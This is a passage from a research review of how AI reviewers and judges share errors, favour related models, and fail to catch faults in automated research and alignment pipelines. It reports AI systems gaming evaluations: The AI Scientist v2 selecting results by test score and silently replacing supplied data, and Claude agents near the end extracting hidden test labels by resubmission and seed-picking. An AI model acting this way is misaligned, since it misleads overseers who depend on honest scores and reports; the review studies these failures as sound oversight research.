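Second, the models judged fixed claims with reasoning switched off, and none reviewed another model's work. A reviewer in a pipeline reads the generator's argument as well as its conclusion. In the small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. Gorbett and colleagues also expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. The catch rates in the first table may therefore be too optimistic.

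### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without one. They gave each model a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one, even if the evaluator doesn't know which it is.

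The share of pairs on which both models accept both the true and the false claim is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, which the researchers call the consistency floor. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one model rejected the true claim, so the check can't distinguish the shared error from agreement on the truth.

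After a correction for many models' tendency to answer yes to almost anything, the check found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' own answers. Without the correction, it seemed to find between 71% and 98%, depending on the dataset, because answering yes so often produces contradictions. For mass-mean probes, it found as little as 5%, because a probe trained on both claims of each pair seldom contradicts itself even when it is wrong.

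A low floor is therefore not evidence that two models share few errors. In the training experiment example, both models might accept the claim that the new method reduced errors and reject the claim that it did not. They would pass the check perfectly and still share the error about the crashed runs.

Low probe confidence also helps identify errors among jointly accepted claims. The researchers ranked these claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. In the bottom 10%, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. A team with access to activations could use this ranking to decide which claims a person should read first. However, a detector trained on both models' activations did slightly worse than one trained on the better model's activations alone.

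### Accurate models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice tests to compare many more models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On HELM, a public leaderboard with results for 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

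Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two unrelated students who didn't know the answer would agree more than a third of the time. Comparing pairs of models is more informative, and Kim and colleagues used a regression to see which characteristics were associated with higher agreement.

On HELM, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to how often two models agreed. Accuracy made a much larger difference. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which includes many models built on the same base, accuracy mattered less than a shared developer or base architecture. The same increase in accuracy added 5 points, while sharing a developer added almost 7 and sharing a base architecture almost 8.

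Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Their measure subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

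This measure equals r when the two models are equally accurate and we count only whether each answer is right. The full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to each option. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar errors, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

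Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the shared errors. If a key is wrong, the most accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer, and the benchmark will count this as a shared error. Neither study measured how much this contributes.

If the trend is real, upgrading a reviewer lowers its error rate but also raises r, which offsets part of the benefit. In the first table, if an outsider's error rate fell from 10% to 5% and r stayed at 0.26, the share of errors it catches would rise from 67% to 78%. If r also rose to 0.36, the share would reach only 71%, less than half the gain.

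### Nine judges and about two votes

One remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to ask several and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people.

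Kohli used a formula from survey research to express the overlap as a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1/0.391). On two similar datasets and a test in which judges chose the better of two answers, the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

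The best single judge beat the majority vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points on three of the four tests and was 0.2 points behind on the main one. But a team needs an answer key to find out which judge is best. On the main test, the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with an average of 67.5% for individual judges, so a vote is still better than picking a judge at random.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If their errors were independent, nine judges of this accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than majority answers on the items where at least one judge disagreed, 37% of which were wrong.

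Using judges from different families did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective size fell to 1.9 votes, because the better judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

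Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share. But ambiguity can't explain the whole overlap, because the judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. This is consistent with Pombal and colleagues' finding that a committee from five model families reduced the bias towards GPT-5's and Claude's programs but didn't eliminate it.

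### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge that shares a candidate's errors will also overrate that candidate. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers to thousands of difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

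All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. After adjusting for those models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Goel and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. As with self-preference, shared mistakes could explain the higher scores without any favouritism.

Kim and colleagues studied a judge model that graded other models using its own answers as the key. The judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and this overrating was greatest for models from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

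*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family on open-ended work, which has no right answer. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how much different judges supported the same candidate family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes bias with quality, as a raw self-preference rate does. In this experiment, that measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family. The table shows each family's average score, where a win counts as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0.

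| Candidate family | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Corrected lift | Natural measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The Qwen judge looks very biased and the Yi judge looks fair by the natural measure, but they are equally biased after the correction. Yi's answers were the weakest, so the Yi judge's bias only led it to rate them as highly as the other models' answers.

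The lift stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for answer length and human judgments of quality. The human check is limited, since the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. The estimate may also be too low, because the judge changed its choice in 55% of cases when the answer order changed, and the researchers counted those cases as ties, which hides any preference the judge had. Over half of the effect disappeared when they accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, though this doesn't prove that predictability caused it.

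### Models trained on the judge's output

Models from different companies can also be related by training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against each other.

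The researchers' score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate across both teachers. If two equally good students each won 60% of the time with their own teacher as judge and 40% with the other's, the score would be 20%, since 60% is 20% higher than the 50% average. Because the score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student, it avoids the problem that Awuni and colleagues identified.

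For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 24% for the Mistral students and 28% for the Qwen students. For students of Llama and Gemini, it was 16% for Mistral and 22% for Qwen. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. This could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that each favours both students equally, which could happen if GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

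Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer is itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

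The second row shows a student linked only indirectly to the judge. A student trained on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and the bias was almost as strong. A judge from an older series of the same family showed little bias. In this experiment, the bias depended more on a model's training data than on which company developed it.

The judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so explicit recognition is an unlikely cause of the bias. Yet a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges therefore seem to respond to style and format that the students had picked up. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

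It was also much smaller, at about 5%, when the researchers used the teachers only to choose between pairs of answers, not to write them. A developer who can't avoid using a related judge could therefore reduce the problem by changing how the student is trained.

Outsiders often can't tell whether two models are related in this way, because most developers don't disclose their training data. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public information that connects the two models.

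### Pairing two reviewers

A pipeline that runs two reviews can use both a related model and an unrelated one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on the 30 documents and 150 planted errors from the earlier study of fresh contexts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed them in new sessions.

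| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The difference of 14 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0. Claude's review found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4's found 64, with 35 in common. Both missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. Putting the counts into the formula for false agreement gives a correlation of about 0.31, so the two models tended to miss the same errors even though different companies had developed the models.

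The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, rather than because the two models were different. The fairest test compares the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, which Song could do for 29 of the documents. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3. Most of the gain over two Claude reviews could therefore have come from GPT-5.4's greater capability. Consistent with this, single reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different family, scored no higher than Claude's own.

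The data also have problems. The session that ran the Claude reviews copied them into files without keeping the original output, so Song describes them as unverified. The three runs of Claude's fresh-context review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the first. With other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%, so mixed pairs still found more, but how many more is uncertain.

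Language may have biased the comparison, as in the earlier study. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so the Korean list of errors may have made Claude look worse than it was.

Which model scored higher also varied with the type of work, which averages over all the documents don't show. On code, Claude's fresh-context reviews had an F1 score of 41%, compared with 30% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On technical tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 41%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they give teams a reason to test reviewers on their own kind of work.

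Outside reviewers can also introduce new mistakes. Song attributed about 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were complaints that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

### When a different model is worth using

If two available reviewers are about equally accurate, the evidence favours the one from a different family than the generator. The expected gain is modest, but choosing that reviewer has little downside. If the related reviewer is clearly more accurate, it will usually be the better choice. Given the average correlations from Gorbett and colleagues, a related reviewer makes up for sharing more of the generator's errors if its error rate is 6.6% and the unrelated reviewer's is 10%. If the pipeline can run two reviews, it is sensible to use one related and one unrelated reviewer, provided the unrelated one is a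 strong model.

The case for an unrelated judge is stronger when the judge has to choose between candidates, because bias toward a related one can decide the winner. Awuni and colleagues found that putting one judge from the same family as a candidate on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a balanced panel. A team comparing a model trained on GPT-4o's output with one trained on Gemini's should use neither teacher as the only judge.

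A team can replace these averages with its own measurements by collecting real errors from its generator and counting how many each reviewer catches. It needs a fairly large sample. If a reviewer catches 67 of 100 errors, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so 100 errors are too few to reliably distinguish that reviewer from one that catches 58.

Errors can also become less correlated without a change of model. Dai and colleagues kept the same model but had it describe each task in two formal languages with different structures. When they built the languages from random halves of the same material, the model repeated its mistake in both, and the gains appeared only when the structures were incompatible. For the report with the crashed runs, the equivalent would be to have a reviewer recompute the result from the raw logs without seeing the generator's script. Even a reviewer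 from the same model family would then have to choose independently how to handle the crashed runs.

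## Automated research systems that review their own papers

In most of the studies so far, researchers controlled which model wrote an answer and which one judged it, and many had an answer key. Automated research systems are harder to study. Such a system proposes an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper, which the same model or a related one then reviews. There is usually no answer key, because the result is supposed to be new.

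*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that FARS, a commercial system, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. It also reports that another system, ARIS, ran more than 20 experiments overnight, removed unsupported claims from its draft and raised the draft's review score from 5.0 to 7.5. The draft may have improved that much, or the revisions may only have suited the reviewer.

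### How The AI Scientist works

The best-documented of these systems is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions. One modifies code that people supply. The other, also known as The AI Scientist v2, starts from a broad topic and writes its own code. It generates ideas, discards those too close to earlier work, tries many variants of an experiment in parallel and develops the most promising ones. It then writes a paper and reviews it.

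A longer version of the article, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), lists the models behind v2.

| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Proposing ideas and criticising code | OpenAI's o3 |
| Writing the experiment code | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Checking plots and choosing which experiments to continue | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Writing the paper | A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 |
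| Reviewing the paper | OpenAI's o4-mini |

The reviewer comes from the same developer as the models that propose the idea and write the paper. The system gets some external feedback from running the code, since it detects crashes and tries to fix them. But a program can run without errors and still test the wrong thing, and only other models check for that in the automated loop.

The reviewer reads the text of the finished paper, without the code or the experiment logs. It writes five separate reviews following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The same model then combines them into a decision. Because all five reviews come from one model with one prompt, they can easily repeat the same mistake.

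### Testing the reviewer on human papers

Lu and colleagues compared the automated reviewer's decisions with those of ICLR, another major conference. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which o4-mini might have seen in training, and a separate set from 2025, which it could not have seen. Their human baseline came from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. Lu and colleagues treated one committee's decisions as correct and counted how often the other disagreed.

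| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy averages how often a reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. The automated reviewer does as well as people by this measure, but it accepted about half of the bad papers, while the human committee's main error was rejecting good ones. Accepting bad papers is the worse error in a pipeline that needs to stop faulty work.

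The automated reviewer also had a higher F1 score for identifying acceptable papers, at 0.62 and 0.67 on the two sets, against 0.49 for the human committee. But F1 tends to rise with the share of acceptable papers in the pool, which was 35% and 44% in the ICLR sets and 27% in the NeurIPS experiment. With the same error rates and a share of 27%, the automated reviewer would have scored about 0.54 and 0.51, so most of its advantage comes from the difference in the pools.

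The ICLR data may also have made the task easier. The accepted papers were final versions, revised after review, while the rejected papers were the original submissions. A reviewer could tell some accepted papers from rejected ones by polish alone.

The reviewer's strictness depends heavily on the model and prompt. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues told o4-mini to reject papers when uncertain. Its acceptance rate for previously rejected papers fell from 45% to 18%, but its rejection rate for previously accepted papers rose from 15% to 41%, so balanced accuracy barely changed. With the standard prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 74% of the rejected papers and GPT-4o only 3%. Yamada and colleagues also asked o4-mini to reconsider its own review. Its balanced accuracy stayed at 72% after one reconsideration and fell to 70% after two, which fits the earlier results on intrinsic self-correction.

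### Scoring the system's own papers

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on human-written papers, then used it to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Papers from newer models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. They write that this trend "strongly implies" that future versions will be much more capable. Each point on their graph is an average over only three or six papers.

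Papers also scored higher when the system could run more experiments. For each experiment budget, the researchers generated six papers from three ideas and reviewed each paper five times. They calculated the margin of error as if all 30 reviews were independent evidence about the budget, but repeated reviews of one paper are not, so the true margins are wider.

The validation on human papers doesn't establish that these scores measure research quality. Among human papers, clear writing and careful formatting often go with careful research, because both take skill and time, but a language model can write fluently about an experiment it got wrong. Newer models may also score higher partly because their writing or judgments are more similar to o4-mini's.

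An early version of the system, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a paper proposing a method for generating simple two-dimensional shapes. The main numbers matched the experiment logs, and the method improved on the baseline for some shapes. But a bug kept one part of the method from working as intended, and the paper named the wrong hardware. It also described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better. Yamada and colleagues write that finding the true shortcomings took some expert knowledge, and that the automated reviewer only partly caught them.

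Some evidence also supports the reviewer. On all three topics for which people supplied the starting code, the reviewer gave papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet a higher average score than papers by GPT-4o, which is from the reviewer's own developer. The researchers ranked the two models in the same order when they read the papers themselves. If the reviewer favoured its own developer's models, the effect was too small to reverse the ranking.

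### The workshop submission

For an outside check, Lu and colleagues submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from AI systems, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance. The researchers withdrew it, as they had planned to do with any paper that passed. The other two would not have been accepted. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

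Nobody edited the papers, but people chose which ones to submit. They picked three of 161 ideas, then selected from 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts for those three. They also checked whether the code carried out the proposed idea, which is external feedback that the automated loop lacks. The result therefore shows that the system can produce a workshop-standard paper, but not how often it does.

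The automated reviewer rated all three papers below the bar for a main conference, as did the research team. After the researchers adjusted the prompt to workshop standards, it passed only the paper that the workshop had accepted. This matches the human reviewers' decision, but passing one of the three papers at random would have matched it a third of the time.

Human reviewers also missed problems. When the team examined the code behind the successful paper, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which the workshop reviewers could not have learned from the paper. One reviewer also misdescribed the method because the paper had not made clear which part of the network it changed.

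### Higher scores for model-written papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) compares model-written and human papers. The researchers took 100 ICLR submissions on ten topics and had two DeepSeek models write a paper from the keywords of each. The models predicted the results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. Three newer models then reviewed both sets on a scale from 1 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance.

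| Reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, model papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, model papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three reviewers gave the model-written papers higher scores and accepted most of them, although these papers reported made-up data. The same reviewers had done reasonably well on a separate set of 100 human-written papers, correctly predicting 66% to 80% of ICLR's decisions.

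Favouritism towards a model's own family is unlikely to explain the gap, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the DeepSeek papers 0.17 points above the human ones, while the other two reviewers scored them 0.24 points above on average. Writing style probably accounts for part of the difference. When a model reworded parts of human papers without changing their content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Some of that rise may be deserved, since rewording can make a paper clearer.

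Li, Gu and colleagues then had two trained annotators judge each of 15 matched pairs without knowing who had written which paper. The annotators preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the model's paper in 10 (33.3%), and rated the other 3 as ties. If they had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would still occur about a quarter of the time.

The 15 pairs were also those in which the reviewers had favoured the model's paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. Every score contains some random error, and the largest gaps tend to be those where the error favoured the model's paper. The check therefore exaggerates how far the reviewers usually depart from human opinion. But if the scores reflect quality at all, these pairs should also include the model's strongest papers relative to the human ones. People might therefore have preferred the human papers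 even more often across all 100 pairs, and a random sample would have shown whether they did.

The study also had a model revise papers that had scored below 6, in response to their reviews. Scores usually rose, by about 0.3 to 0.4 points for most combinations of author and reviewer. Some increase is likely even if the papers didn't improve, because papers chosen for low scores will include some that scored low by chance. People examined 174 complaints that rewording could have fixed and that appeared in the first reviews but not the second. The revisions had addressed only 81 of them, and the other 93 problems were still in the papers. A system that revises until its reviewer stops objecting could easily count such problems as fixed.

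The reviewers also undervalued papers about the failures and risks of models, such as bias audits. They scored these papers 0.31 to 0.48 points below papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from people. A pipeline that selects papers by such scores would tend to discard work that exposes problems.

### Faults that the finished paper hides

A reviewer that sees only the paper may be unable to detect a serious fault. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four such faults in The AI Scientist v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and picking results by their test scores. The researchers invented a task so that the models could not have seen it in training. In this task, a program must learn a hidden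 rule for sorting sequences of coloured shapes.

Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data or chose measures to make its results look better. But when the researchers showed The AI Scientist v2 the benchmarks' best scores so far, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when they withheld the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever their difficulty.

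To detect leaks, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score is a warning sign. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy three times and 97% once. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data of its own, and its papers did not always mention this.

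The clearest fault was choosing methods by test score. Researchers normally choose a method using training and validation data and keep the test data for a final check. If they choose by test score, they tend to pick a method that was lucky on the test. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on all the data. They then reversed the test scores and left the rest unchanged, so that the worst candidate had the best test score.

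| System | Chose the best candidate | After reversal | Chose the worst candidate | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The labels "best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation results, which the reversal did not change. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times. Instead, The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst candidate almost half the time. A paper based on that choice would report a good test score and could leave out the other four candidates.

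Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model could find the four faults. For each fault, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects, half of them faulty, and instructions on what to look for. The table shows how often its verdict was correct.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
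| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When given only the paper, the model detected faults about as well as guessing. Adding logs and code improved detection of every type of fault, but the size of the gain is uncertain for leaked data and flattering measures. These two faults were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For the leaks, they describe changing the code and logs. If they left the paper unchanged, no reader could have found the leak from the paper alone. The gains of 15 to 16.5 points on the other two faults are better evidence that logs and code help.

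Even with everything available, the model missed 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one in ten projects were faulty, the model would correctly flag 78 out of 1,000 and wrongly flag 270. Such a check could help a person decide where to look but could not replace their review.

### What agreement between reviewers establishes

When there is no human or experimental check, researchers sometimes treat agreement between several model reviewers as a sign that the scores are right. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) uses three model reviewers to compare five research systems: FARS, two versions of The AI Scientist, CycleResearcher and Data-to-Paper. Each system wrote a paper for each of 15 proposals, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 75 papers from 1 to 5.

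FARS came first with all three reviewers. Gemini's and Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.907, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal take as validation of the method. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of only about 0.32 with either set, and Ravideshik and Kejriwal conclude that it applied different criteria.

The individual scores suggest a simpler explanation for both figures. Claude gave the lowest possible score to all 60 papers from the other four systems, and Gemini gave it to 59 of them. Claude scored all 15 FARS papers above that minimum, and Gemini scored 14 of them above it. The high correlation between Claude and Gemini therefore reflects a single distinction between FARS and the other systems. Among the FARS papers alone, their rank correlation is only about 0.17. GPT-5.4 gave most papers a 2 regardless of which system wrote them, so its scores could hardly correlate strongly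 with any others.

Gemini and Claude both saw a large difference between FARS and its competitors, but their agreement doesn't show that they can rank papers of similar quality or that the FARS results are correct. Both might have responded to the same superficial feature, and in Kohli's study of nine judges, Claude and Gemini had the most strongly correlated errors of any pair. The comparison also favoured FARS because it used FARS's own proposals, and because a model merged three separate AI Scientist papers into one before the review. A few human reviews, or an attempt to reproduce some of the experiments, would have provided a reference point.

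### Three explanations for a generous review

When a model gives a good review to a faulty paper written by a related model, it may be showing self-preference, it may share the misunderstanding that caused the fault, or it may be a weak reviewer that would have passed the same fault in anyone's paper. All three would produce the same high score, so the score alone can't distinguish between them.

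In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from major machine learning conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts people had written with a model's help. At ICLR, model-assisted reviews gave model-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, and gave other papers scores 0.25 points higher. After accounting for paper quality, the researchers attributed the 0.38-point difference to leniency towards weak papers in general, rather than a preference for model-assisted writing. Model-assisted papers benefited more from this leniency because more of them were weak.

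Reviews written entirely by models were especially poor at separating good papers from bad ones, because their scores fell within a narrow range. Suppose human-written papers deserve an average of 6 and model-written papers an average of 4, but the reviewer moves every score 70% of the way towards 6. The human-written papers still average 6, while the model-written papers average 5.4. The reviewer has overrated the model-written papers by 1.4 points, even though it ignores authorship. This effect can't explain the results of Li, Gu and colleagues if the human-written papers were better, because narrowing the range of scores doesn't change which group scores higher.

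Other studies find the same weakness with ordinary conference papers. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that most models scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did, and made their largest errors on papers that people had rated poorly. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models used a narrower range of scores than people did, and that the conclusions depended on the model. Many model reviewers would therefore probably give a system's papers high scores, whether or not they are related to that system.

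To separate the explanations, researchers would have to put the same fault in papers by models related to the reviewer, by unrelated models and by people. A weak reviewer would miss it equally often in all three groups. If the reviewer usually caught the fault in other papers but missed it in those by related models, self-preference would be more likely, because a shared misunderstanding could not easily explain the difference. If it missed the fault in all three groups while equally capable unrelated reviewers caught it, a misunderstanding of its own would be more likely, and researchers would then have to check whether the writer shared it. The studies of whole systems have not made this comparison. Li, Gu and colleagues came closest by using reviewers from three developers, but all their model-written papers came from DeepSeek.

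## Alignment research done and checked by related models

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to check whether they do. Developers now use models for some of this work, including close relatives of the models under study. If both the researching model and its reviewers miss a mistake, people could come to trust a later system that is unsafe.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Measuring whether a change in training changes how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees is a crisp task. Judging whether a safety argument is sound is a fuzzy one, as is predicting whether a method that works on today's models will work on much stronger ones. People can do some fuzzy tasks easily, such as judging whether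 a picture shows a bus, but the paper is about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

In two studies published by Anthropic in 2026, Claude agents worked on well-defined alignment problems. Both studies used benchmarks to decide which methods worked, so they test whether models can do alignment research when something other than the models checks the results.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

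The April study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a problem that stands in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a strong model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as it would have done with correct labels. The score is

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

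If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% but would have reached 80% with correct labels, the score is 0.75.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on predicting which of two chat answers people preferred. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum and a code store. They proposed methods, ran experiments and sent predictions to a server, which held the correct labels and returned only the score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, their best method scored 0.97. Two of the study's human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23.

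The comparison favours the agents because the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well on the test data, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

The methods are better tested on tasks and models they were not developed on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. Wen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems to try a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but also note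 that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they develop their ideas on.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without improving their methods. Some extracted the labels of the test examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and resubmitting. If the score rose, the new label was correct. Others trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored highest by chance and used it to train the next generation of models.

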